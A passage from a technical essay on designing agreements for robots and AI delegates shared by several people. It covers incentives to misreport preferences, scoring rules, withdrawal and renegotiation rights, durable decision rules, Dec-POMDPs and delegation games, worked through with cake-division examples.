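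### Learning from what people do for themselves

A robot can also discourage lying by making people give up some reward to do it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to a robot that serves several people with different utilities. It focuses on a "bandit apprentice" game, named after slot machines, in which each option, or arm, gives each person a fixed reward that the person already knows. People take turns pulling an arm and keep what they get. The robot sees who pulled which arm but not the reward, and then chooses an arm itself, aiming for the highest total utility.

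Even when people are honest, this robot may not learn enough from them. A robot with one user can copy that user's favourite choice, but a robot with several users may never see anyone choose the best compromise. The sequel, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), gives an example with rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 for the other. These are Alice's and Bob's cake utilities divided by 50. Alice takes the whole cake on her turns and Bob does the same on his, so the robot never learns how much they like half.

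Lying is costly because people live with their own choices. If Alice takes half a cake on her turn in order to mislead the robot, she loses 10. If the robot acts only once afterwards, its action can't be worth more than 30 to her, so more than three such lies can never pay. In general, let $T$ be the number of turns each person gets, $R^*$ the reward from that person's favourite arm and $\Delta$ the gap between it and the next best. If

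$$T>\frac{R^*}{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta}$$

then picking one's favourite on less than a fraction $\gamma$ of the turns is always worse than being honest. Suppose the robot counts each person's commonest choice as a vote. Alice must then lie on at least half of her turns to change her vote, and with seven turns that already costs more than she could gain.

The sequel calls a procedure "collegial" if people earn a large enough part of their rewards through their own work. It writes $\beta$ for how much a person cares about the results of that work compared with the results of the robot's action, so each person maximises

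$$\beta\,R(\text{own work})+\mathbb{E}[R(\text{robot's action})]$$

If no reward exceeds $M$ and $\beta>M/\Delta$, every way of learning from the work gives each person a best strategy that doesn't depend on the others. When rewards are whole numbers, the gap $\Delta$ is at least 1, so $\beta>M$ is enough. For the cake, $M/\Delta$ is $30/10=3$. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem, which covers choices that matter only through their effect on the group's decision.

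A smaller penalty can still deter lying. Suppose Carol joins Alice and Bob, the three vote on the three divisions, and the robot breaks ties at random. If one of the other votes is for halving and the other is for Bob, an honest vote by Alice produces a three-way tie, worth 16.67 to her. Voting for half gets her 20, so she gains 3.33 by lying. She therefore lies if there is no penalty, but votes honestly if she must also live with her choice for one turn, because she would lose 10 on that turn. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that in such a vote, a third of all possible utility functions give some reason to lie when $\beta=0$, and a ninth when $\beta=1$.

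This method protects less well the longer the robot will serve. If it divides 1,000 cakes after the learning period, Alice could profit from up to 3,000 lies, so people would first have to work for themselves for a very long time. A week's trial before years of service provides hardly any protection against lying.

When lying benefits people, they usually exaggerate. Many learning methods look for behaviour that matches the average of everyone's demonstrations. If Alice wants the robot to spend 60% of its time in the kitchen and Bob's demonstration spends 20% there, her demonstration should spend 100% there, because the average is then 60%. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find the best false demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of finding it won't deter anyone. In their simulated grid, the strategic person became honest once $\beta$ exceeded about 100.

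Their real-world example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was repeating racist remarks within a day, after pranksters sent it extreme messages. They argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. That may be right, but the deterrent would be colleagues' opinions, which would discourage sincere but unpopular views as well as pranks. By contrast, what Alice gives up by taking half a cake depends only on her own tastes.

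The robot can learn more than each person's favourite option by rewarding them only for options they haven't yet chosen. Each person then reveals their whole ranking, and the robot picks an option at random, favouring those ranked highly. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with $M$ options, even in the worst case, the best possible total utility exceeds the expected total by at most a factor that grows like $\sqrt{M\log M}$. For Alice and Bob, the procedure halves the cake only about 30% of the time, which is slightly worse than choosing a division blindly.

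### Paying for accurate forecasts

Beliefs have one advantage over tastes, which is that events can show how good they were. A proper scoring rule pays or fines forecasters so that they do best on average by stating their true probability. For example, the robot could fine Alice $S(1-r)^2$ if the cake is red and $Sr^2$ if it is green, where $r$ is the probability of red that she reports and $S$ sets the size of the fine. If she really believes $p$, she expects to pay

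$$S\big[p(1-p)+(r-p)^2\big]$$

Only the second term depends on her report, and it is smallest when $r=p$.

The fine may not keep her honest, because she also cares who gets the cake. If she believes 75% and claims just over 80%, she gains 7.5 in cake and loses only $0.0025S$ through the fine. To deter this lie, $S$ must be about 3,000, a hundred times what a whole cake is worth to her. No value of $S$ is enough for every belief, because the policy jumps at 80%. If she believed 79.9% and claimed 80.1%, she would gain about 8 and lose only $0.000004S$. The robot could instead use lotteries to change the division gradually, or the parties could take forecasts from people with no stake in the policy.

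Priority shifting itself applies the logarithmic scoring rule, which is also proper, because the logarithm of a party's weight adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the party gave to the machine's observations. If Alice believes 75% but claims 85%, she expects to lose only about 3% of her weight relative to Bob's on the first cake, but a factor of about 30 over 100 cakes. Priority shifting therefore discourages persistent exaggeration when the machine runs for a long time, but not a lie about one important event.

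No scoring rule can check a utility function, because nothing the machine later observes will show whether half a cake was really worth 20. Reports of evidence can be partly checked. Bob can hide a sign he has seen, but inventing one is harder if he has to hand over the original record.

### Using future turns instead of money

When parties use a machine repeatedly, they can give up some of their future demands in exchange for having today's met. *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2015) works out the best way to do this when one person's needs are private and a neutral designer can commit to a rule.

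Suppose Alice asks to borrow Bob's robot on Saturdays. It is worth 60 to her when she is busy, which is 60% of the time, and 40 otherwise. Bob loses 50 each time he lends it, and everyone knows this. Alice should have the robot only when she is busy, but she always wants it. The designer therefore gives her a budget, which is the average utility per Saturday that she is still due under the rule, with each Saturday counting 5% less than the one before. A budget of 52 means she gets the robot every Saturday, and a budget of 0 means she never gets it.

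If her budget is 36, it falls to about 35.2 when she takes the robot and rises to about 37.3 when she doesn't. That difference is worth exactly 40 to her today, so she gains nothing by claiming to be busy on an ordinary Saturday. On a busy Saturday, she gets 60 from taking the robot and gives up 40. If the budget drops below 12, it keeps shrinking even when she doesn't take the robot.

The rule is efficient for a while, but eventually Alice gets the robot either every Saturday or never again. With these numbers and the best starting budget, the chance that she never gets it again is 60%, however patient the parties are. When the parties are more patient, this permanent outcome arrives later, which makes the average loss small. *Dynamic Allocation without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2020) calls this long-run outcome polarization. Real owners might well refuse to honour it.

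A simpler scheme gives each person a fixed number of tokens, but its losses shrink more slowly as people become more patient. Guo and Hörner also cite numerical work on two people who trade favours, which is closer to Alice and Bob's case. In that work, simply counting favours can waste up to 30% of the possible gain. For machines with very many owners, Combe, Nora and Tercieux (2024), in *Dynamic assignment without money*, study budgets of virtual money that people spend at posted prices. They prove that, under mild conditions and when people report only rankings, these schemes are the only efficient ones that get people to report honestly.

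All such schemes work only if what the parties want changes over time. If Alice's Saturdays were always busy or never busy, she would lose as much by giving up a future Saturday as she gained today, and the designer could learn nothing from her choices. The designer can therefore use future turns to settle who uses the machine this week, but not to learn how strongly a state holds a permanent political aim.

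### Feedback to learned models

People who rate a language model's answers have the same reasons to exaggerate. The 2025 work on strategyproof reinforcement learning from human feedback found that one strategic rater can ruin the result. Suppose a model's caution is set by averaging the ratings of three owners, who want it at 2, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Honest ratings average 4.3. If the third owner reports 10 instead of 6, the average rises to 5.7, close to the 6 that owner wants.

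With the median, the setting is 5, and the third owner can't raise it by asking for more. But the median ignores how strongly anyone feels, and it reliably prevents this kind of exaggeration only if everyone has one favourite point on one scale. A model's behaviour varies on thousands of scales, so a rater can give up something unimportant on one to gain on another. Collegial learning would suggest watching how people use the model for their own work, where a bad answer harms them, instead of asking them to rate answers they will never need. This too deters people from lying only when they would lose more from the bad answers than they would later gain from the lie.

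### Signs of misreporting

A report is worth checking if it lies just beyond a point where the policy changes. The robot can recompute the policy with each report moved by a few percentage points, as in the first table, and see who gains from the exact figure. The parties can use this to decide which reports to check, but it doesn't prove that Alice misreported, because honest beliefs sometimes fall just beyond such a point by chance.

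Reported beliefs are more suspicious when they change in response to other people's interests. Alice has reason to revise her probability of red when she hears Bob's, since he may have seen something, but not when she learns how much he likes cake. The parties can test for this by recording beliefs separately, before anyone discloses utilities or fallbacks, and asking for an explanation of later changes. They can also compare what a party asks the machine to do for everyone with what it chooses when it alone bears the result. Tay's pranksters would have stood out because their messages were so extreme and numerous.

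A track record helps expose false reports, but slowly. If Alice claims 85% every day and the truth is 75%, it takes about 90 cakes for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Even then, she may be overconfident rather than lying. A side bet is quicker. Someone who believes 85% should accept a bet that wins 2 on red and loses 8 on green, while someone who believes 75% expects to lose 0.5 on it. But Alice would accept that loss to maintain a lie that gains her 7.5, so the bet's stakes have to be comparable with the policy's.

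## Keeping the agreement in force while the machine runs

Before the robot looks at the cake, Alice and Bob each value the colour policy at 27. Once the robot has seen red, Alice is about to get 30 and Bob nothing. If Bob can unplug the robot at that moment, the agreement lasts only as long as he prefers not to unplug it.

### What the losing party still expects

Desai and colleagues worried that parties who join because they expect a compromise may be tempted to end the cooperation once they expect little from it. To see when that might happen, they returned to the two runs on the frozen lake, where party 1 believes that every move succeeds and party 2 believes that one in five goes wrong. From each point on the agent's path, they simulated 100 further runs under the losing party's beliefs and averaged that party's reward.

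In the run without slips, party 2's estimate stayed high until frame 9, then fell sharply as the agent turned away from goal 2. Until then, party 2 thought a slip was likely, and one slip would have given party 2 all the weight. In the run on slippery ice, party 1 knew after one slip that the agent would never go to party 1's goal.

Party 2 can attribute eight successes in a row to bad luck without concluding that it was wrong about the ice, because it believed such a run had a 17% chance. Bob can do the same with a red cake, which he thought 10% likely. The simulations only measured what each party expected, and neither party could leave.

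The agreement is in most danger when the losing party learns from what the machine has seen. If he still trusts his own forecasts, he may stay because he expects to regain his weight. Suppose the robot divides a new cake every day, Alice and Bob started with equal weights, and there have been ten more red cakes than green. Leaving is worth 5 a day to Bob. If he still gives green a 90% chance, he expects the lead to shrink by 0.8 a day, so that the weights are level again after 12 or 13 days and he gets nearly every cake after that. He therefore stays if the robot has more than about 15 days left to run. If he now shares Alice's view, he expects almost nothing from staying and leaves at once.

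### A right to withdraw

Suppose the agreement lets either person withdraw after the robot has seen the colour, and that withdrawing is worth 5. The policy now has to leave the loser with at least 5. On red, the robot can give Alice the whole cake with probability 3/4 and halve it with probability 1/4. Bob then expects $\tfrac14\times20=5$ and Alice 27.5. On green, it does the reverse. Before the robot looks, each person expects

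$$0.9\times27.5+0.1\times5=25.25$$

which is 1.75 less than the full bet but still well above the 20 they get from halving. If withdrawing is worth $r$, each expects $27-0.35r$, and the bet disappears when $r$ reaches 20.

The right to withdraw limits the bet, because the robot now follows the colour policy only three quarters of the time. An onlooker who thinks both colours equally likely would approve, because by their estimate the right raises each person's expected payoff from 15 to 16.25.

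The right to leave also has to expire before the robot draws lots. Otherwise, Bob would wait for the draw and leave whenever it gave Alice the whole cake. With only three divisions available, the robot would have to halve every cake to keep both people in, and each would be back to 20.

Letting the loser reopen the bargain does more damage than letting him leave. Suppose that when Bob leaves, the robot stops working for Alice too, leaving her with 5 as well. After a red cake, Bob can threaten to leave unless they negotiate again. They no longer disagree about the colour and have equal fallbacks, so the Nash solution is to halve the cake. If both foresee this, the bet is worthless from the start. Under these assumptions, a right to leave lowers each one's expected payoff by 1.75, and a right to renegotiate lowers it by 7.

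### Three dates for judging a rule

Everyone can see the colour of the cake, but agreements are harder to keep when the parties learn things privately after signing, because a rule can then look good or bad depending on when they judge it. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) compare six concepts of efficiency, based on three different times at which a rule can be judged.

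| Date | What each party knows | A change is an improvement if |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Nothing private yet | each party expects to gain |
| Interim | Its own private information | each party expects to gain, whatever it has privately learned |
| Ex post | Everyone's information | each party gains, whatever anyone has learned |

At each of the three dates, one can compare a rule with everything a fully informed planner could do or only with incentive-compatible rules, which gives six notions of efficiency. For example, *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) calls a rule interim incentive efficient if no other incentive-compatible rule is at least as good for every party, whatever that party has learned, and better in at least one case.

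The later the parties evaluate a rule, the harder it is to improve, because a change has to suit each party in more situations. A rule that is efficient ex ante is therefore also efficient at the interim date when compared with the same alternatives. This doesn't guarantee that nobody will want to replace the rule after learning their private information.

### An efficient rule that everyone votes to replace

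Holmstrom and Myerson show that people may unanimously reject an incentive-efficient rule. For example, suppose the shared robot has time for one job on Saturday. Alice may have guests coming on Sunday, and Bob may be sleeping after a night shift. Each possibility has a 50% chance, independently of the other. Alice and Bob each know only their own situation.

| Job | Alice, no guests | Alice, guests | Bob, rested | Bob, night shift |
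|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook lunch | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Tidy the garden | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Build a terrace (noisy) | 0 | 80 | 0 | −80 |

They have agreed that each will report their situation and the robot will then follow this rule:

| | Bob reports that he is rested | Bob reports a night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports no guests | Cook lunch | Tidy the garden |
| Alice reports guests | Build the terrace | Tidy the garden |

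The top right entry removes Bob's incentive to claim a night shift when he is rested, even though both people would rather have lunch in that case. When he is rested, telling the truth gets him lunch or the terrace, worth 10 on average, and claiming a night shift gets him a tidy garden, also worth 10. If a night shift led to lunch whenever Alice had no guests, he would always claim one, and the robot would never build the terrace. The rule is worth 35 to Alice and 10 to Bob on average. No incentive-compatible rule has a total above 45, so this one is efficient both ex ante and interim.

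On Saturday, Alice has no guests, and a neighbour suggests that the robot cook lunch instead of following the rule. Alice expects 15 from the rule and 20 from lunch, so she votes yes. Bob expects 10 from the rule, whether or not he is rested, and 20 from lunch, so he votes yes too. The rule is efficient because always cooking lunch would be much worse for Alice when she has guests, but that gives nobody a reason to vote against lunch on a day when she has none.

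Such a vote causes trouble if Bob expects it every week, though a single one seems harmless. His report then matters only when the vote fails, which happens only when Alice has guests. If he is rested and says so, the robot builds the terrace, so he claims a night shift instead. The robot ends up cooking when Alice has no guests and gardening when she does. Bob's average rises to 15, but Alice's falls to 25. She would be better off if she couldn't vote for lunch on the days she wants it.

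Evans and Reiche (2013), in *Mechanism Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation*, define a rule as durable if the parties would never vote unanimously for an alternative proposed by a neutral third party, whatever each of them privately knew. Holmstrom and Myerson prove that some rules are both efficient and durable.

Alice and Bob could at least write a rule that survives the vote for lunch. The robot would cook whenever Alice had no guests. If she had guests, it would toss a fair coin between lunch and the terrace when Bob was rested, and tidy the garden when he had worked a night shift. Bob still has no reason to lie, because when he is rested, the coin toss and the garden are both worth 10 to him. This rule is worth 27.5 to Alice and 15 to Bob. Their total is 2.5 less than the original, which is half the loss from ignoring the vote. To be fully durable, the rule would also have to survive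 every other proposal.

### What a vote gives away

Serrano and Vohra (2005), in *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games*, work out what people learn from voting itself. Someone's vote for a change matters only if everybody else accepts it too, so a careful voter asks what the others must know if they accept. If Alice accepts lunch, Bob can infer that she has no guests. If Bob is rested, he then realises that the original rule would give him lunch anyway, so he is indifferent to the change. If he has worked a night shift, he still gains 10 from it.

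Serrano and Vohra also don't let any party propose the change, because a proposal could reveal private information. If Alice proposed lunch, Bob would learn about her guests before anyone voted. They also assume that a failed vote can't affect the old rule, for instance because the parties have already sent their reports and can't alter them. Bob then can't change his report after he sees Alice vote no, but he can still lie in it if he knows beforehand that a vote is coming.

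### Agreeing before or after the parties know their situation

*Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) starts from when the parties bind themselves. Some argue that they can reach an incentive-efficient result if they agree on a procedure before any of them learns anything private. If they already have private information, they may reveal some of it while bargaining over the procedure, which can limit what they can achieve. For example, Alice's preference for one Saturday rule over another would suggest whether she had guests.

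Crawford also found that the restriction can be avoided. Under at least one set of bargaining rules, parties who already know their situation can reach the same incentive-efficient results as parties who signed earlier. Two governments that have missed the chance to sign early therefore have reason to negotiate over the procedure for their talks. But they would already hold their secrets when agreeing on that procedure, so some of the difficulty would arise at that stage instead.

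### Surviving what the rule itself reveals

Even if nobody proposes a change, people can learn enough from a rule's operation to want to abandon it. In *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem*, Green and Laffont (1987) consider two people who first talk without commitment and then sign an agreement. Each sees the other's message before signing and can still revise their own. A rule survives only if neither wants to change anything after seeing the messages.

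The original Saturday rule fails this test. If a rested Bob sees that Alice has reported guests, he switches his report to a night shift and gets the garden instead of the terrace. The rule with the coin toss passes, because both reports are then worth 10 to him. But he would switch if he could still change his report after the coin toss had selected the terrace.

Green and Laffont show how restrictive the test is. In their main model, two people decide whether to start a joint venture, and good news for either makes it look better to both. A rule that passes the test can give the venture only two probabilities of going ahead, one high and one low, so the probability can't change gradually with the evidence. Full and honest reports usually reveal too much. The parties do better with a few coarse messages, such as "promising" and "unpromising", which leave each of them too unsure of the other's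 evidence to want to change course.

In a smaller example with four equally likely combinations of evidence, the rule with the highest total utility fails the test. The rule that lets one person decide passes, and so does the rule of going ahead only if both agree. But some mixtures of those two rules fail, because one person stops reporting honestly after learning what the other saw. Critch's theorem relies on the machine being able to mix any two policies, so parties who can revise their reports until the last minute may have fewer efficient policies to choose from than the theorem suggests. They can avoid this particular problem by drawing lots between the two rules before anyone reports.

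Replacing a rule that isn't durable takes a unanimous vote, but a single dissatisfied person can upset a rule that fails Green and Laffont's test. They note that a durable rule may fail the test, and that a rule that passes isn't obviously durable.

Evans and Reiche found a case in which the chance to renegotiate does no harm. A regulator writes a schedule of quantities and prices for a buyer and a seller, and only the buyer knows how much the goods are worth to them. After the buyer orders, the seller may propose a new contract. If the seller could infer the buyer's valuation exactly from the order, the seller would use it to take all the remaining gain. In equilibrium, the buyer instead orders at random from the quantities meant for buyers with the same or lower valuations. The seller is then too uncertain about the valuation to do better than offer the original schedule again, and the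 buyer picks what they would have picked if nobody could renegotiate. This result holds if the quantities don't rise too steeply with the buyer's valuation and are never lower than the seller would have offered without a regulator. It covers one informed party and payments in money, so it fits a company buying time on a shared system better than a couple.

### How the right to leave changes who decides

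When parties decide together repeatedly, the right to leave also shapes the balance of power between them. In Caro Burnett and Carrasco's undated working paper *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision Taking*, two people choose a point on a scale in every period. Each has a favourite point that changes at random and the other can't see, and they can't pay each other. As with Alice's budget for borrowing Bob's robot, someone who reports an extreme favourite gives up some say later in exchange for more say today.

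The price works only if people can be made to pay it. Carrasco and Fuchs showed that when neither person can leave, patient people come very close to efficiency, but one of them eventually loses all say and never gets it back. Alice's budget ended in a similar way.

If both parties can leave, the agreement must always give each at least what they would get alone. Caro Burnett and Carrasco prove that the result then falls short of efficiency by at least a fixed amount, however patient the parties are. But neither party ends up as dictator. Power keeps changing hands, and in the long run it doesn't matter who started with more. A party close to leaving gets less say over the present choice than they would if leaving were impossible, because they have no future say left to give up in exchange.

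If only one of the two parties can leave, that party eventually makes every decision, because only the party that can't leave can lose all its say. For example, if a ministry and its supplier share a system and only the supplier can take its business elsewhere, an agreement that gives them equal say on the first day could still leave the ministry with none. These results assume that both parties hold the same beliefs about how their preferred options vary, so they leave out the shifts in priority that come from forecasting. But both kinds of shift require a party to accept a bad future, and a right to leave limits how bad that future can get.

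The designer has more freedom when leaving is final than when participants can skip single decisions. In *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025), a participant who refuses once gets only their outside option from then on. They therefore compare that option with everything they still expect from the arrangement, and staying has to be worthwhile on average at every belief the arrangement might lead them to. If Bob could sit out single days, he would take his 5 whenever he expected no cake and come back on the green days.

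### Writing these choices into the agreement

Everyone who shares a machine will want a way to stop it in an emergency. The emergency stop should be separate from the right to withdraw, because otherwise Bob could use it to withdraw whenever the robot observed red. After an emergency stop, the robot should keep the same priority weights and resume the same policy. A party that gains from delay could still misuse the stop, so the log should record who pressed it and why.

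With two parties, amendments should obviously require both to agree, but the Saturday example shows that even a unanimous amendment can do harm if it takes effect at once. A delay helps. Suppose amendments take effect after a month and Alice can't know that early whether she will have guests. Always cooking lunch is then worth 10 to her on average, compared with 35 under the existing rule, so she votes no. With the delay, the parties vote ex ante again, but they also have to wait to correct real mistakes. In a larger group, a majority could vote away whatever the agreement guarantees to the losers, so clauses that protect a minimum share need unanimity even if others don't.

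| Choice | What it prevents | What it costs in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may leave | The loser walking out, if someone can enforce the ban | Nothing by the parties' own beliefs, but the loser may get 0 |
| Either may leave before the lots are drawn, for 5 | The loser being left with less than 5 | 1.75 each |
| Either may leave after the draw, or reopen the bargain | The loser being held to a bad result | 7 each, because the bet disappears |
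| Unanimous amendments at once | Saturdays on which the robot does a job that both like less | 5 of the total of 45 |
| Unanimous amendments after a month | Votes based on what the parties know about this Saturday | A slow response to mistakes |
| A rule that already cooks when Alice has no guests | A successful vote for lunch | 2.5 of the total of 45 |

A deposit can make withdrawing less attractive. If whoever withdraws loses a deposit worth 2, withdrawing is worth 3 instead of 5, and each party's expected utility rises from 25.25 to 25.95. Parties should want a large deposit if they think the bet is good, but a small one if they suspect they are only betting on each other's mistakes, because a small deposit leaves more for whoever turns out to be wrong.

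The log should contain every observation, the probability each party's model gave it, the resulting weights and any random draws. Each party can then recompute what the machine should have done. Without this record, the losing party could claim the robot had misread the colour.

By contrast, the robot should keep Alice's private report about her guests from Bob until he can no longer change his own report. It can't hide her report permanently, because Bob will know what she said once the robot starts building the terrace. It also shouldn't announce the result of a coin toss while anyone can still withdraw or revise a report.

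The parties also have to decide whether to display the priority weights during the run. On the frozen lake, party 2 could have watched its weight shrink for eight moves before its own forecast of the reward dropped. An early warning gives a losing party time to raise a problem, but also time to leave while it can still gain by leaving. Hiding the weights achieves little if the parties know the policy and can see the observations, because they can calculate the weights themselves. If they can't see the observations either, the loser finds out only when the machine changes direction, and can't check whether it lost fairly.

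## Modelling the case in which each party has its own learned agent

Suppose Alice and Bob each buy a robot instead of sharing one. They still share a kitchen, and what one robot should do depends on what the other does. So they still need a shared policy, but it is now a joint policy with a rule for each robot. Each robot is a delegate, a learned model that acts for one party only.

Unlike a single machine, two delegates can have different observations and goals. The case where only their observations differ is easier.

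### Different observations, one aim

A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, is a POMDP with several agents. Each agent receives its own observations and picks its own actions. The next state depends on all the actions together, and the agents share one utility function. An agent's policy can use only what that agent knows.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob both want a cake from the shop and agree about everything. Each robot's battery has an even chance of being charged, independently of the other's, and each robot knows the state of its own. Both robots can see whether it is raining. Each must then go or stay without sending the other a message. One cake is worth 40 in total to Alice and Bob, who will halve it. If both robots bring one home, the total is 30, because the second cake wastes money. If both robots set out in the rain with charged batteries, they will crash, for a loss of 20.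 A robot that sets out with a flat battery gets stuck outside the door, for a loss of 10.

A strategy for one robot covers four situations (wet or dry, charged or flat), so each robot has $2^4=16$ strategies and there are 256 pairs. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, shorten the search by imagining a coordinator who sees only what all the agents see. Here, that is the weather. The coordinator doesn't know which batteries are charged, so it can't simply send a charged robot. Instead, it gives each robot a prescription, which is a rule for turning the robot's private observation into an action, such as "go if charged". If $c$ is the common observation and $y^i$ is what robot $i$ sees privately, then

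$$(\gamma^1,\gamma^2)=d(c),\qquad a^i=\gamma^i(y^i)$$

where $d$ is the coordinator's strategy and $\gamma^i$ the prescription for robot $i$. Each robot has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs to compare for a dry day and 16 for a wet one. That makes 32 comparisons instead of 256. The table shows three of the pairs, including the best for each kind of weather.

| Prescriptions | Average total on a dry day | Average total on a wet day |
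|---|---|---|
| Both robots go if charged | 27.5 | 15 |
| Only Alice's robot goes, and only if charged | 20 | 20 |
| Only Alice's robot goes, charged or not | 15 | 15 |

If the robots could tell each other about their batteries, they would send one charged robot whenever they had one, which is worth 30 in any weather. So a radio link would be worth 2.5 on a dry day and 10 on a wet one.

The coordinator doesn't have to exist. Both robots have all the information it would have, so each can do the coordinator's calculation and follow the prescription meant for it. They only need to break ties the same way. On a wet day, sending only Bob's robot is as good as sending only Alice's, and if the robots chose different answers, they could crash or both stay at home.

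For longer tasks, Nayyar and colleagues give every agent a local memory and access to a shared one. A fixed protocol determines what each agent adds to the shared memory and when. For example, the agents might share everything after a delay of a few steps. The coordinator's problem is then an ordinary POMDP whose actions are prescriptions, so methods for planning with one decision-maker apply. According to the overview *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013), researchers had already used variations of this approach for particular patterns of sharing, including delayed sharing.

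The method helps most when the agents have most of their information in common. A robot with ten private yes-or-no facts could be in any of 1,024 private situations, so with only two actions it has $2^{1024}$ possible prescriptions.

Improving one robot's strategy at a time while the other's stays fixed takes less computation, and is roughly what happens when two delegates learn side by side. Nayyar and colleagues warn that this method may not find the best joint plan. Suppose Alice's battery is charged 80% of the time and Bob's 50%. If Bob's robot already goes on wet days when it is charged, Alice's robot does best to stay at home, and the total averages 20. Sending only Alice's robot would average 32, but both robots would have to change their strategies at once.

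Critch's hidden coin also works here when Alice and Bob have different beliefs. A designer can add the coin to the state of the Dec-POMDP and plan for both robots together. But the priority weights that both robots can calculate depend only on what both have seen. If only Alice's robot sees the colour of the cake, the colour policy relies on that robot to leave the green cakes for Bob. The robot will do so if it aims to carry out the joint plan, but not if it serves only Alice.

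### When the delegates' aims differ

A partially observable stochastic game is like a Dec-POMDP except that each agent has its own utility function. The coordinator can still hand out prescriptions, but the agents now follow them only if it suits them. For every private observation $y^i$ and every other action $a'$ that agent $i$ could take, we need

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U^i\,\big|\,c,y^i;\gamma^i(y^i),\gamma^{-i}\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[U^i\,\big|\,c,y^i;a',\gamma^{-i}\big]$$

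where $\gamma^{-i}$ are the prescriptions that the other agents follow. Over many steps, the condition has to hold at each one, and the expectations have to include how an action now changes what the others later see and do.

The colour policy fails this test if only Alice's robot sees the cake. When the cake is green, her robot gets her 0 by obeying the policy and 30 by taking the cake. Asking the robot to report the colour first doesn't help, because if one report earns Alice more than the other, her robot will always make that report. Alice and Bob can bet through separate robots only if both robots see the colour or there is some other way to check it.

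The condition can also fail when nothing is hidden. Suppose each robot can either share the cake or try to grab it. If both try to grab it, they race as in the earlier example. The race spoils part of the cake, and each robot has an even chance of winning what is left.

| | Bob's robot shares | Bob's robot grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's robot shares | 20, 20 | 0, 30 |
| Alice's robot grabs | 30, 0 | 12.5, 12.5 |

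Grabbing is better for each robot's owner whatever the other robot does, so neither robot will obey an instruction to share. But both owners would rather both robots shared than both grabbed. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to make cooperation worthwhile, which is to let each robot hand its decision over to a mediator. The mediator follows a public rule. If both robots hand over their decisions, it makes both share, and if only one does, it makes that robot grab. When Bob's robot hands over its decision, Alice's gets 20 by doing the same and at most 12.5 by making its own decision.

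Tewolde and colleagues prove that agents can reach any outcome in this way if all of them prefer it to some equilibrium of the original game. However, both robots may refuse to hand over to the mediator, because if Bob's robot refuses and grabs, Alice's robot gets 12.5 whether or not it hands over. The mediator must also be able to act for both sides and follow its published rule. Two states that set up a mediator would therefore still be sharing a machine, though perhaps a much simpler one.

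### Control and cooperation

Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether it is enough to align each machine with its own user. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a model for stating that question exactly. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Every combination of the agents' actions has a utility $u^i$ for agent $i$ and a possibly different utility $\hat{u}^i$ for its principal.

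Control concerns how well an agent serves its own principal, and cooperation concerns how well the agents work together. Each has two parts.

| | Alignment | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How similar the agent's preferences are to its principal's | How close the agent comes to its best response to what the others do |
| Cooperation | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another's | How far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best achievable total |

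All four measures run up to 1. For example, the alignment between agent $i$ and its principal is

$$\mathrm{IA}^i=1-\tfrac12\,m(\hat{u}^i_\nu-u^i_\nu)$$

where the subscript $\nu$ means that both utility functions have been shifted and rescaled to a standard size, and $m$ measures how large the remaining difference is. This gives 1 if the two have the same preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones.

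In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two driverless cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they took different roads, they would average 4. The traffic jam is a failure of cooperation, and if a passenger would have preferred the sea view, there is also a failure of control.

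Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect control can still leave the principals with almost the worst possible welfare. We can see how by changing the numbers in the cake game. Suppose each owner gets 100 if both robots share and 1 if both grab. If only one robot grabs, its owner gets 101 and the other gets 0. Grabbing is still always better, since 101 beats 100 and 1 beats 0, so both robots grab and each owner gets 1. Each robot wants exactly what its owner wants and makes no mistakes. But the owners lose 99 compared with sharing, which is 98% of the range from 0 to 101. More generally, if sharing gives 1 each, grabbing alone gives $1+e$ and both grabbing gives $e$, the loss is

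$$\frac{1-e}{1+e}$$

of the range, which approaches 100% as $e$ approaches zero.

This can also happen when the agents' preferences are nearly identical. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, the loss approaches 100% as the number of actions grows, even though the agents' preferences become almost the same. The traveller's dilemma, one of the games in *CoopEval*, is an example if the players have enough prices to choose from. Two players each name a price. If the prices match, each player gets that amount. Otherwise both get the lower price, plus 2 for whoever named it and minus 2 for the other. If prices run from 2 to 100, both players want high prices and disagree only about the bonus. But each does better by naming slightly less than the other, so they end up with 2 each instead of 100.

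The agents in these games lack collective capabilities. Sourbut and colleagues define these capabilities by their results, whether they come from promises, communication or institutions. They also note that agents with better collective capabilities would never have faced a real Prisoner's Dilemma. So their result supports Critch's claim that aligning each machine with its own user isn't enough, but doesn't rule out Christiano's hope that capable assistants would find ways to make deals.

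They also prove a limit on how far the principals' average utility $\hat{w}$ can fall below the best achievable average $\hat{w}_\star$:

$$\hat{w}_\star-\hat{w}\;\le\;\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i\hat{m}^i(1-\mathrm{IA}^i)+r^*\big[(w_0-w_\epsilon)+(1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star-w_0)\big]+R$$

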